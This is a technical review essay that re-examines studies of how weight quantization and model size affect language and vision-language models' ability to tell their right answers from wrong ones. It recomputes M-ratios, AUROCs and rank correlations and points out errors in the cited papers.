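Cacioli's study of quantization was unplanned. An early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, also by Cacioli, had estimated the model's M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) in four trivia domains, using the Q5_K_M format. Science was lowest at 0.79, while the other three were between 0.96 and 1.20. The natural next step was to train the model's self-monitoring only in science, where it seemed weak.

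Cacioli preregistered the experiment and trained the model on 651 examples from science questions, chosen to raise its confidence when it was right. The controls included one version trained on the same number of examples from all domains and another trained only on geography. Another version was trained on the science examples at half the learning rate.

None of the four hypotheses was supported. The training changed the model's token probabilities, doubling the gap in average log-probability between right and wrong science answers from 0.076 to 0.152. But meta-d′ in science was 0.54 after training, compared with 0.66 for the untrained model. A wider gap between the averages doesn't make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart if the scores within each group also spread out.

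Cacioli attributes the failure to a mismatch between number formats. The diagnosis came from the Q5_K_M version of the model, but the software that merged the trained weights into the model could not produce Q5_K_M files, so the evaluation ran at 16 bits. At 16 bits, the untrained model's M-ratio in science was 1.44, the second highest of the four domains. On this account, the training was meant to fix a weakness that the 16-bit model did not have.

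### The same questions in both formats

To check this, Cacioli ran the untrained model on the same 3,000 evaluation questions in both formats, with the same software and graphics card. This comparison was not part of the preregistered plan. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| Domain | d′, Q5_K_M | d′, 16-bit | meta-d′, Q5_K_M | meta-d′, 16-bit | M-ratio, Q5_K_M | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, Q5_K_M | AUROC, 16-bit |
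|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.891 | 0.559 | 0.540 | 0.862 | 0.606 | 1.542 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.675 | 0.722 | 0.415 | 0.339 | 0.615 | 0.470 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 0.410 | 0.648 | 0.497 | 0.518 | 1.210 | 0.798 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 0.365 | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.663 | 1.352 | 1.436 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

Arts moves from last place by M-ratio at Q5_K_M to first at 16 bits. The AUROC ranking is arts, history, geography, science in both formats. Cacioli concludes that quantization shifts d′ by different amounts in different domains, which changes the M-ratio because d′ is its denominator, but that the underlying ability to tell right answers from wrong ones keeps the same pattern across domains.

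The table also undermines the explanation for the failed training. Science has the highest M-ratio at Q5_K_M too, so the weakness Cacioli had diagnosed was absent on the new questions even in the original format. A change of format therefore isn't needed to explain why the diagnosis didn't carry over.

### What the division does

Geography shows the effect Cacioli describes. Its meta-d′ hardly changed, but d′ rose from 0.41 to 0.65, so the M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, fell from 1.21 to 0.80.

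In arts, the fall in d′ explains only half of the change in the M-ratio (meta-d′/d′), which rose from 0.540/0.891 = 0.61 at Q5_K_M to 0.862/0.559 = 1.54 at 16 bits. The fall in d′ and the rise in meta-d′ each multiplied the ratio by about 1.6.

It is also doubtful that d′ measures performance on the task here. As with other open questions, it seems to describe how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and the published values fit this reading. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC would follow directly from d′:

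$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This formula reproduces all eight AUROCs in the table to within 0.03. The M-ratio in this study therefore seems to divide one measure of self-assessment by another, which makes a change in it hard to interpret. In July 2026, Cacioli removed the M-ratio from *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* because of this problem.

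Even where d′ does measure task performance, small values make the ratio unstable. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warned that it can take rather extreme values when d′ is small. Suppose the true M-ratio is 1 and the estimate of d′ is off by 0.1:

| True d′ and meta-d′ | M-ratio if d′ is 0.1 too low | M-ratio if d′ is 0.1 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.80 |

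Three of the eight d′ values in the Llama comparison are below 0.5, and none reaches 0.9. Cacioli acknowledges that the M-ratio is unstable when d′ is this low and advises against interpreting it alone.

Extreme values also occur in data from people. In *Measuring metacognitive performance*, Guggenmos (2021) examined experiments in which participants made choices and rated their confidence. Even among participants with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, 4% had an M-ratio above 1.5 and 2.4% had a negative one. The 1.54 for arts would fall in the top 4% of that group.

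### Checking the rank correlations

Cacioli summarizes the comparison with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. For $n$ domains whose ranks differ by $\delta_i$ between the two formats, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

By M-ratio, arts moves from rank 4 to 1, history from 3 to 4, geography from 2 to 3 and science from 1 to 2. The squared differences are 9, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 12:

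$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 12}{4 \times 15} = -0.20$$

The paper reports this correlation as 0.00, which is an error. The error makes little practical difference, because four domains are too few to distinguish a weak negative correlation from none. It may come from the earlier diagnosis, whose ranks have a correlation of exactly 0.00 with the 16-bit ranks.

The M-ratio order also changes when the format stays the same, which is a more serious problem. In the earlier diagnosis at Q5_K_M, which used a different set of questions, geography ranked first, followed by arts, history and science. That order has a correlation of −0.40 with the Q5_K_M order in the table above, so changing the questions reordered the domains at least as much as changing the format. Cacioli says arts had the lowest M-ratio in both samples, but in the earlier paper's table it ranks second, at 1.13.

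The trained versions provide another comparison, because they all answered the same 3,000 questions at 16 bits. The science-trained version's M-ratio order has a correlation of −0.20 with the untrained model's, the same as between the two formats. The geography-trained version's order is the exact reverse of the untrained model's. Training could have caused these changes, but even the version with the lower learning rate, whose overall accuracy stayed at 67.6%, had an M-ratio of 0.87 in history, compared with 0.47 for the untrained model. Such large changes after so little training suggest that much of the M-ratio pattern is noise.

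The perfect correlation for AUROC is also weaker evidence than it seems. Four domains have 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in 24. At 16 bits, the AUROCs for history and geography differ by only 0.004, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.03. Sampling error could have swapped those two domains, which would have lowered the correlation to 0.80.

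Another measure gives this order some independent support. The revised version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* also reports the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the confidence score removes. On the earlier questions at Q5_K_M, this share was 0.33 in arts, 0.26 in history, 0.25 in geography and 0.16 in science. The order is the same as for AUROC, so this model probably judges its answers better in arts than in science.

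The AUROC can change even if the order of the domains stays the same. If quantization lowered the AUROC by 0.10 in every domain, the rank correlation would still be 1.00. From Q5_K_M to 16 bits, the AUROC fell by 0.030 in arts and rose by 0.039 in geography, and the range across domains shrank from 0.091 to 0.037.

The average AUROC over the four domains was 0.009 higher at 16 bits. The standard error of this difference is about 0.015 if the two runs are treated as independent. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with quantization lowering the AUROC by almost 0.04.

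### One run in each format

The model generated its answers at a temperature of 1.0, so the software drew each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A second run with the same weights would give different answers and confidence scores for some questions. In the seven-model study, Cacioli avoided this by always taking the most probable token, noting that sampling would mix the model's way of expressing confidence with sampling noise.

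Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variance of a test score into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\bigl[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\bigr] + \mathrm{E}_x\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\bigr]$$

Here $A$ is the model's score on question $x$, and $\epsilon$ stands for the random draws that produce the answer. The first term is data noise, which arises because another set of questions could be easier or harder. The second is prediction noise, the variation between repeated answers to the same question.

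Using the same questions for both formats removes much of the data noise but leaves the prediction noise. Wang found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons of models. Fixing the random seed doesn't remove prediction noise when the weights differ, because once the two versions produce different tokens, the rest of their answers can diverge.

Cacioli reports only one run in each format, without confidence intervals for the differences between them. The training experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. The 90% interval for the change in arts meta-d′ between the untrained and the science-trained model ran from −0.50 to 0.12, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.19. The change of 0.32 between formats is 1.7 times that standard error. A change at least this large would appear by chance in at least one of the four domains about three times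 in ten.

The difference in arts d′, 0.89 for the quantized model and 0.56 for the unquantized one, is harder to dismiss. If d′ comes from splitting the answers near the middle of the confidence scores, the difference is about 2.6 times its standard error. But its direction is unexpected, because the quantized model has both the higher d′ and the higher AUROC. Rounding could conceivably improve the ranking of answers in one domain, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence for that.

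Repeated runs in each format would help show whether precision or sampling noise caused the gap. If two runs at Q5_K_M had arts d′ values of 0.89 and 0.60, noise alone could explain the gap. If several runs at Q5_K_M stayed near 0.89 and several at 16 bits stayed near 0.56, noise would no longer be a plausible explanation. Averaging the runs would also make smaller effects detectable, because the variance due to prediction noise is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

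Such a result would not show whether rounding has a special effect or any similar disturbance to the weights would do the same. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) controls for this in a different experiment by adding random noise with the same error energy as 4-bit rounding to the 16-bit weights.

### How far the AUROC result reaches

Cacioli recommends AUROC over the M-ratio when diagnosis and deployment may use different formats. That advice is reasonable, since the M-ratio has no clear meaning here and is unstable at low d′. But Cacioli's reason, that AUROC is insensitive to d′, is wrong. Fleming and Lau explain that AUROC changes with task performance even if the efficiency of self-monitoring does not. Guggenmos points out that someone who guesses more often will have a lower AUROC, because even an ideal observer can't predict which guesses will turn out right. If quantization makes a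 model guess more often, that alone can lower its AUROC.

Other test conditions can also matter more than the number format. The same model had an overall AUROC of 0.83 in the earlier Q5_K_M run, which used different trivia questions at the same temperature. In the follow-up, none of the four domains exceeded 0.71 at either precision. Combining domains can raise an AUROC somewhat, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because accuracy at 16 bits differed little across the domains (65% to 71%).

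The study therefore gives better evidence about the measures than about precision. A reader who saw only the M-ratio would conclude that quantization had greatly changed the model's self-assessment. The AUROC ranks alone would not show any loss that the four domains shared.

The result is also too narrow to show that AUROC is robust to quantization in general, though Cacioli cites it for that claim in the seven-model study. The seven-model study used confidence stated as a number, while this result comes from the token probabilities of one 8B model at more than five bits per weight. Ferdous tested a smaller model with coarser rounding and found that the AUROC of internal confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.80.

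## Qwen2-VL: changing size and precision in turn

The drop from 0.95 to 0.80 comes from an experiment in which Ferdous changed precision at a fixed size, and then size at a fixed precision. The experiment used Qwen2-VL, a family of Alibaba models that answer questions about images. Changing one factor at a time is a clear improvement on designs like that of *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which compares a 7B Qwen model at 4 bits with a 0.5B Hugging Face model at 16 bits, so that size, precision and developer all differ. But the evidence comes from one preprint by one independent researcher, with 100 photographs and three configurations.

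### The experiment

The photographs come from Food101, a public collection covering 101 dishes. For each photograph, the model had to choose the dish's name from four options, with the three wrong ones drawn at random from the other 100 dishes. The prompt included a worked example and instructions to reply in two lines, with an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

Ferdous showed the models each photograph in 19 versions, the clean original plus six kinds of damage at three strengths each. The damage imitates what happens to phone pictures: JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilting and loss of resolution. The darkest version keeps 15% of the original brightness and adds random noise. The 100 photographs produced 1,900 answers per configuration and 5,700 in total. The models always output the most probable token. The software stopped any run whose photographs or options differed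 from those of the first run.

The 4-bit models used NF4 with double quantization.

| | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.935 |
| Share of replies with a readable confidence number | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| AUROC, stated number | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, internal confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve, internal confidence | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.008 |

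These are averages over the 19 conditions, leaving out the AUROC wherever a configuration made too few errors to define one.

Quantizing the 2B model lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, but lowered the internal AUROC by 0.15. Going from 2B to 7B at 4 bits raised the internal AUROC by 0.18 and accuracy by 4.7 points. Most of the accuracy gain came from the worst images. The gain was 21 points on the darkest images, 13 on those with the strongest glare, 13 on the most heavily compressed, and 5 or less elsewhere.

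The risk-coverage areas agree with the AUROCs, and differences in accuracy don't explain why the areas differ. Ranking the answers at random would give an area equal to the error rate, which is 0.096, 0.112 and 0.065 for the three configurations. The measured areas are 18%, 43% and 12% of those values, so the quantized 2B model ranks its answers worst.

Calibration error alone would not have revealed these differences, because it stayed between 0.01 and 0.07 for every configuration and both signals. The 16-bit 2B model's stated confidence had a lower calibration error than its internal confidence (0.011 against 0.053), though the stated confidence was far worse at finding errors.

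### A threshold set on clean images

A deployed system usually has one confidence threshold and can't adjust it for every dark photograph. Ferdous therefore set a threshold at which each model answered 90 of the 100 clean images, and applied it unchanged to the damaged ones. The published figures work out to these answers per 100 photographs:

| | 2B, 4-bit: right | 2B, 4-bit: wrong | 7B, 4-bit: right | 7B, 4-bit: wrong |
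|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88 | 2 | 90 | 0 |
| Darkest | 42 | 6 | 39 | 0 |
| Strongest glare | 53 | 12 | 44 | 0 |

The 7B model gave no wrong answers above the threshold in any damaged condition. On the darkest images, it was right 80 times out of 100, but only 39 of its answers were above the threshold, so 41 right answers were withheld along with the 20 wrong ones. Having no errors in 39 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of about 7%.

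Ferdous concludes that the 7B model is the only one whose threshold can be trusted after such calibration. But the published table has no row for the 2B model at 16 bits. That model's internal AUROC was 0.95, much closer to the 7B model's than to that of its own quantized copy, so its threshold might also have been reliable. The test supports preferring 7B over 2B only when both run at 4 bits.

### The missing cell

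The one configuration Ferdous did not run, the 7B model at 16 bits, would not have fitted on the 16 GB graphics card. In the model card for the 4-bit version, Qwen, the Alibaba team behind these models, reports that the 16-bit version uses 16.07 GB of memory even with a single input token.

Even without that run, the maximum of AUROC limits what it could have shown. Let $x$ be the internal AUROC that the 7B model would have had at 16 bits. Since $x$ cannot exceed 1,

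$$x - 0.98 \le 0.02 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x - 0.95 \le 0.05$$

The first difference is the loss from quantizing the 7B model, and the second is the gain from size at 16 bits.

| Simple effect on internal AUROC | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss from quantization at 2B | 0.15 |
| Loss from quantization at 7B | at most 0.02 |
| Gain from size at 4 bits | 0.18 |
| Gain from size at 16 bits | at most 0.05 |

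The interaction between size and precision is at least 0.13 on the AUROC scale, whatever the result of the missing run would have been. Size has a large effect only at 4 bits.

There is no matching lower limit. If rounding helped the 7B model, $x$ would be below 0.98, and if $x$ were below 0.95, the larger model would be the worse judge of its own answers at 16 bits. Such a benefit is conceivable. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* found, in over 700,000 evaluations of models that link images and text, that quantized versions often beat their originals on both accuracy and uncertainty.

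This changes how to read the paper's main claim, that scale sharply improves the internal signal. Of the 0.18 gained between 2B and 7B, 0.15 offsets what the small model lost to quantization, and only 0.03 is an improvement on the small model at full precision. Ferdous explains the 7B model's win by saying that the gain from size (0.18) exceeds the loss from quantization (0.15). But the loss of 0.15 is the 2B model's. The 7B model, which Ferdous recommends, lost at most 0.02. Ferdous lists measuring quantization at only one size as a limitation, but does not mention measuring size at only one precision.

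Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the missing comparison in *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*. They ran Qwen2-VL 7B at both precisions on VQAv2, a benchmark of open questions about photographs, but used two other 4-bit methods and measured confidence as the product of the token probabilities rather than the mean. Accuracy fell from 83.0% to 82.2% with one method and 82.5% with the other, and the area under the risk-coverage curve rose from 0.038 to 0.041 and 0.039. In relative terms, errors rose by 3% to 5% and the area by 3% to 8%, so the lower accuracy may account for most of the change, with little or no harm to the ranking of answers by confidence.

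That fits a small loss at 7B, but it doesn't show that size is the reason the loss is small. Idefics3, an 8B model from another developer, did worse in the same tests, where its area rose from 0.063 to 0.074 and 0.070. Kurz and colleagues did not test the 2B model.

Their 8-bit results suggest an easy way to fill the gap. Qwen2-VL 7B had the same calibration error and area under the risk-coverage curve at 8 bits as at 16, and its accuracy was within 0.1 points. According to Qwen's figures, an 8-bit version needs about 10 GB of memory for short inputs, so Ferdous could have run it on the same card as a stand-in for the missing configuration.

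### The same numbers in log-odds

The interaction of at least 0.13 depends on measuring effects as differences in AUROC. Because of the ceiling at 1, a model that scores as high as the 7B one will look robust to rounding almost by necessity. A common remedy is to convert each value to log-odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This has no upper limit. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 then counts about as much as going from 0.98 to 0.991, because each multiplies the odds by about 2.25.

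An AUROC of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that a right answer outranks a wrong one. The odds are 4 to 1 at 0.80 and 49 to 1 at 0.98. So quantization divided the 2B model's odds by 4.75. If it did exactly the same to the 7B model, there would be no interaction on this scale, and the missing value would follow from the other three:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{19 \times 49}{4} \approx 233, \qquad x = \frac{233}{234} \approx 0.996$$

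| | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.95 (19 to 1) | 0.80 (4 to 1) |
| 7B | 0.996 (233 to 1), if effects add in log-odds | 0.98 (49 to 1) |

The missing AUROC could be 0.996. Quantization would then lower the 7B model's AUROC by 0.016, about a tenth of the drop for the 2B model, but the two drops would be equal in log-odds. If the missing value were 0.98, the 7B model would be more robust on both scales. If it were 0.999, the 7B model would still be more robust in AUROC but less robust in log-odds, because quantization would have divided its odds by about 20.

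So the direction of the interaction in log-odds is unknown, and the interaction would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size. With 6 wrong answers and 94 right ones, there are 564 pairs to rank. An AUROC of 0.98 means about 11 pairs are in the wrong order and 0.996 means about 2, a difference that one unusual photograph could produce.

Another unbounded scale is $d'$. If effects add in $d'$, the formula from the previous section that links it to AUROC predicts an AUROC of 0.998. All of these calculations start from averages over conditions. Simply converting each condition to log-odds and then averaging doesn't work, because the 7B model's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, and a value of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds.

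The appropriate scale depends on the question. Someone deciding what to run cares how often a model ranks a wrong answer above a right one, which plain AUROC measures. On that scale, rounding hurts the small model a lot and the large one hardly at all. But this is poor evidence that larger networks are inherently better protected against rounding, because the interaction between size and precision may vanish on another scale.

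### Replies that drop the format

Both large effects depend on a single result, the 2B model's score of 0.80 at 4 bits. If that score had been 0.95, quantization would have had no effect and the larger model would have scored 0.03 higher. This matters because the quantized 2B model's output was clearly unusual, often giving only the name of a dish instead of following the two-line format.

Ferdous scores the accuracy of bare replies fairly, since "Beignets" alone counts if it is the right answer. Internal confidence is harder to keep comparable, because the average covers only the answer's tokens when a reply follows the requested format, but every token when the reply is bare.

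The token probabilities also mean something different in a bare reply. Suppose "beignets" consists of two tokens, and that after writing "Answer:" the model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99. Its internal confidence is their average, 0.97. In a bare reply, the name of the dish comes first, so its first token competes with the word "Answer". If the model gives "Answer" a probability of 0.40 and divides the remaining 0.60 among the dishes as before, the first token of "beignets" gets 0.57. The average drops to 0.78 because the model might have begun with "Answer" instead, although the relative probabilities of the dishes haven't changed.

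A shift of this kind can ruin the ranking when some replies have the format and others don't. Assume that the 36% of replies without a readable number were all bare, and that right and wrong answers were equally likely to be bare. Assume also that the model ranks answers as well as it did at 16 bits, provided that both have the same form. The last column of this invented example gives the chance that the right answer has the higher confidence:

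| Right answer | Wrong answer | Share of pairs | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | Two lines | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Bare | Bare | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Two lines | Bare | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Bare | Two lines | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The overall AUROC is 0.80, the value Ferdous found. The whole loss could therefore come from mixing two kinds of reply, with no harm to the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The example doesn't show that this happened. The shift has to be large to produce the 0.25 in the last row, and the real loss may well come partly from format and partly from damage to that ability.

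The 2B model may have been close to dropping the format even before quantization. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a test of three prompts on the 16-bit model, with five images each, a day before the three-way comparison. The prompt with the worked example produced a readable confidence every time. The other two never did, and one mostly got bare numbers while the other got bare names. If the model is almost equally likely to produce "Answer" or the name of a dish, a small change to the weights can reverse which one it produces. The quantized 7B model followed two of the same three prompts every time, and the third on 55% of the images.

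A general decline in instruction-following is a less likely explanation. Qwen's *Performance of Quantized Models* reports scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, for the Qwen2 text models on which the language parts of Qwen2-VL are based. The 1.5B model scored 29.0 at 16 bits and 27.0 or 29.9 at 4 bits, depending on the method. The 7B model went from 53.1 to 49.4 or 51.4. Size affected these scores far more than precision did, and the smaller model's scores didn't fall more than the larger one's. Neither 4-bit method is NF4, but neither produced a drop comparable to the fall from 99% to 64%.

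A loss through reply format is still, in one sense, an effect of quantization, because anyone who runs this model with this prompt will get the worse signal. If the format causes the loss, the developer can fix it by starting each reply with "Answer:" and letting the model continue from there, which uses no extra memory. That won't help if the rounding has damaged the probabilities themselves. Ferdous has released every individual prediction, so anyone could compute the AUROC separately for bare and two-line replies to find out which is the case.

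### What happened to the stated number

The quantized 2B model seems to have improved on one measure, as the AUROC of its stated number rose from 0.56 to 0.61. But Ferdous could calculate this only for replies that contained a number, and 36% of them didn't. A system that defers by stated confidence has to do something with the rest. Suppose it treats every comparison that involves a missing number as a tie, and that numbers were missing equally often from right and wrong answers. Then 41% of pairs have two numbers, and the AUROC becomes

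$$0.41 \times 0.61 + 0.59 \times 0.50 \approx 0.545$$

which is slightly below the 16-bit model's 0.56. The improvement is gone. On the same assumption, the advantage of the 7B model at 4 bits grows from 0.08 to about 0.15, because it always gave a number.

Ferdous's central conclusion is that the gap between the two signals, described as what the model knows and what it says, widens with size. At 4 bits, the internal AUROC exceeds the stated one by 0.19 at 2B and 0.29 at 7B. At 2B and 16 bits, however, the gap is 0.39, the largest of the three. Quantizing the 2B model narrowed the gap by making the internal signal worse.

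Unless full precision makes the 7B model's stated number worse, the gap narrows with size at 16 bits, contrary to the published conclusion. For the gap to widen, it would have to exceed 0.39 in the 16-bit 7B model. Since the internal AUROC can't exceed 1, that model's stated number would have to score below 0.61, but the 4-bit version scored 0.69.

Still, in all three configurations, the token probabilities were much better at identifying errors than the number the model stated. The larger model (7B) always gave a number, but in 8 of 19 conditions, including every low-light one, that number had an AUROC of 0.60 or lower, so it did little to distinguish correct answers from errors.

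### Few errors, and the same photographs

On average, the 2B model gives about 10 wrong answers per condition at 16 bits and 11 at 4 bits, and the 7B model gives 6 or 7. Most conditions have fewer than these averages, because the darkest images alone account for 40, 41 and 20 errors respectively.

Ferdous's earlier paper lists every condition, and some contain very few wrong answers. On clean images, the 16-bit 2B model made one mistake in 100. Its internal AUROC of 0.92 means that about 91 of the 99 right answers had more confidence than that one wrong answer. The bootstrap interval of 0.86 to 0.97 doesn't account for how another mistake might have ranked, because resampling can only draw the same mistake again. Ferdous singles out four conditions in which the difference between internal and stated confidence is statistically robust, and each contains exactly one wrong answer.

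Averaging over 19 conditions reduces the noise less than 19 independent tests would, because every condition uses the same photographs. If the model misreads a clean photograph, it will probably misread the tilted or compressed version too. For an AUROC of 0.80 with 11 wrong answers, the standard error is about 0.06. The standard error of the average would be about 0.013 if the conditions were independent, but would stay near 0.06 if the same few photographs caused the errors each time. Even in the worse case, the drop of 0.15 is more than twice the standard error, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. The differences in the stated number, 0.05 and 0.08, are less than twice 0.06, so chance could explain them if the errors are shared.

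The earlier paper also works as an unplanned repetition. It tested the same 2B model at 16 bits on 100 Food101 photographs, with the same seed, the same 19 conditions and the same prompt. Averaging its published results gives:

| 2B, 16-bit | Earlier paper | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all conditions | 0.925 | 0.904 |
| Accuracy, darkest images | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy, other 18 conditions | 0.96 | 0.92 |
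| AUROC, internal confidence | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| AUROC, stated number | 0.66 | 0.56 |

On the darkest images, the model does no better than guessing among four options in one paper but is right most of the time in the other. Both runs always took the most probable token, so random sampling of the text can't explain the difference. The cause is unknown, but it might be the random noise in the images, the choice of wrong options or some change in the code. The later paper doesn't cite the earlier one.

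For stated confidence, the two runs of one configuration differ by 0.10, which is more than any effect of size or quantization that Ferdous reports for that measure. For internal confidence, the two runs differ by 0.03. The differences of 0.15 and 0.18 are much larger than that, but the 7B model's lead over the 16-bit 2B model is also 0.03.

### What else differs between the two sizes

This is a better test of size than most because the two models share a family, a developer and a set of instructions. *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports that both use a 675M-parameter vision encoder, the component that converts an image into input for the language model. The language models have 1.5B and 7.6B parameters, which brings the totals to about 2.2B and 8.3B. What Ferdous calls scale is therefore a fivefold increase in the language model alone. The result does not show what a larger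 encoder would do, which might be the more interesting question for dark and blurred photographs.

The encoders are the same size but not identical. Training updated first the encoder alone, then all the weights together, then the language model alone on instructions. In the second stage, each encoder adapted to the language model it was attached to, so the 7B model may also have a better encoder.

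The models also differ in how much training text they had per parameter. Wang and colleagues report a total of 1.4 trillion tokens for the first two stages. If both models saw all of them, the smaller one had about 640 tokens per parameter and the larger one 170, not counting the earlier training of their language models. Based on the scaling studies of quantization, this difference could explain some of the 2B model's fragility.

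### Parameters or precision on a 16 GB card

Ferdous advises using memory for more parameters rather than higher precision. The missing configuration doesn't affect the choice among the other three, because that model doesn't fit in memory. The comparison is also reasonably fair on memory. The 2B model's weights take about 4.4 GB at 16 bits, and the 7B model's would take about 4.3 GB at 4 bits if the software quantized all of them. In practice it leaves some unquantized, and Qwen lists about 7 GB in use for its own 4-bit versions.

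The 7B model is the sensible choice of the three. It was the most accurate and the most robust to bad images, and it always followed the format. The case against the 2B model at 4 bits is also strong, at least with this prompt. But the experiment can't establish that the 7B model judges its own answers better than the full-precision 2B model does, because a lead of 0.03 is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same model. Ferdous calls the recommendation unambiguous, but it leaves out the 7B model at 8 bits, which fits on the card for short inputs and probably loses almost nothing.

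Taken as a general rule, the advice goes well beyond the data. It rests on one pair of models and one 4-bit format, and a rule about memory needs many pairs matched for memory. The task is also narrow. The prompt lists the options, so the model only has to copy one and can't decline to answer, and the three random dishes are often easy to rule out. Ferdous acknowledges that results might differ for open questions and other model families, and warns that in every configuration, accuracy falls so far on very dark images (to 0.80 even at 7B) that a system should check image quality before querying the model.

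## Trading parameters against bits at equal memory

Ferdous recommends spending the memory of a 16 GB card on parameters rather than bits, on the evidence of one small and one larger model. Testing that advice more widely requires a common unit for models of different sizes and precisions. The usual one is total model bits,

$$B = N \times p$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $p$ the number of bits per weight. Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, list Qwen3-8B at 16 bits and Qwen3-32B at 4 bits, which both come to about 15.25 GB. The larger model has four times the weights at a quarter of the bits. (A GB here is $2^{30}$ bytes, which is why the figure is below 16.) On one data-centre graphics card, the two also ran at similar speeds, taking 9.9 and 8.7 milliseconds per token.

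In practice, the two models' memory use matches less closely. Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) measured the same pair at 15.26 and 18.01 GB in *Not All Bits Are Equal*, using GPTQ for the 4-bit copy. That copy works out to 4.7 bits per weight, and their 4-bit copy of the 8B model works out to almost 6. Long replies widen the gap because the larger model also needs a larger cache. At 30,000 tokens, the totals are 19.4 and 25.3 GB. The cache adds little memory for answers of a few words.

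### The rule for accuracy

The approach comes from *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022), which reports more than 35,000 experiments on models from 19M to 176B parameters. At a fixed total number of bits, average accuracy on four tasks rose as precision decreased from 16 to 4 bits, but fell at 3 bits. This held for almost every model family and size.

Going from 16 to 4 bits at equal $B$ buys four times the parameters. If $A(N, p)$ is the accuracy of a model with $N$ parameters at $p$ bits, the net gain is

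$$A(4N, 4) - A(N, 16) = \underbrace{A(4N, 16) - A(N, 16)}_{\text{gain from size}} - \underbrace{\bigl[A(4N, 16) - A(4N, 4)\bigr]}_{\text{loss from rounding}}$$

The 4-bit model scores higher whenever the first term is larger than the second. This happened in Lee and colleagues' Llama results, where the 8B model at 4 bits (AWQ) averaged 67.4 and the 3B model at 16 bits averaged 61.5, even though the 8B model used only two-thirds as many total bits.

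The rule depends on the task. Kim and colleagues found that 4 bits was generally the best use of memory on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But on the competition mathematics of AIME25, Qwen3-32B at 4 bits was a worse use of memory than Qwen3-8B at 16 bits once they counted the cache. The rule also changes when the model is trained to account for the rounding. For 8 GB of memory, *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) finds that the best precision is 2 bits with an evenly spaced grid and 1 bit with a grid fitted to the weights. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that the best precision for a given memory falls as the training budget grows.

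All these results concern accuracy or prediction loss, and the same rule need not hold for self-assessment.

### From 1B to 70B parameters

Ayadi and colleagues extended the comparison to self-assessment in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Their main models were Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B, which Meta made partly from larger models, and Llama 3 at 8B and 70B. They used six main quantization methods at 2 to 8 bits and counted 63 configurations in all. Each configuration answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions in up to 20 tokens each, as well as questions from other benchmarks, including CoQA, a set of conversations about passages.

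Their signal is the entropy of the model's prediction at each token:

$$H_t = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th token in the vocabulary. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and high when many tokens are plausible. Averaging over the reply gives one number per answer. The AUROC of entropy is an error-detection AUROC that treats low entropy as high confidence. Their calibration score is less relevant here because it compares the model's predicted tokens with the reference answer, so it measures how well the model predicts that answer rather than how well it judges its own.

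Ayadi and colleagues also altered the questions in 15 ways that imitate online writing, such as typing errors, repeated words, slang, emoji and single words in another language. They applied each alteration at two intensities, 4 and 16. For changes to words, the intensity is the number of words altered, up to the length of the question.

Accuracy rose with total bits on both clean and altered questions. The AUROC instead peaked for moderately sized models at 4 bits and was lower for larger ones. Ayadi and colleagues report a similar advantage for 4 bits in OPT and Qwen3. They plot the AUROCs of the quantized copies without tabulating them, but give the values for the four 16-bit Llama models on TriviaQA:

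| 16-bit model | Accuracy, clean | AUROC, clean | Accuracy, intensity 4 | AUROC, intensity 4 | Accuracy, intensity 16 | AUROC, intensity 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.338 | 0.683 | 0.192 | 0.636 | 0.078 | 0.578 |
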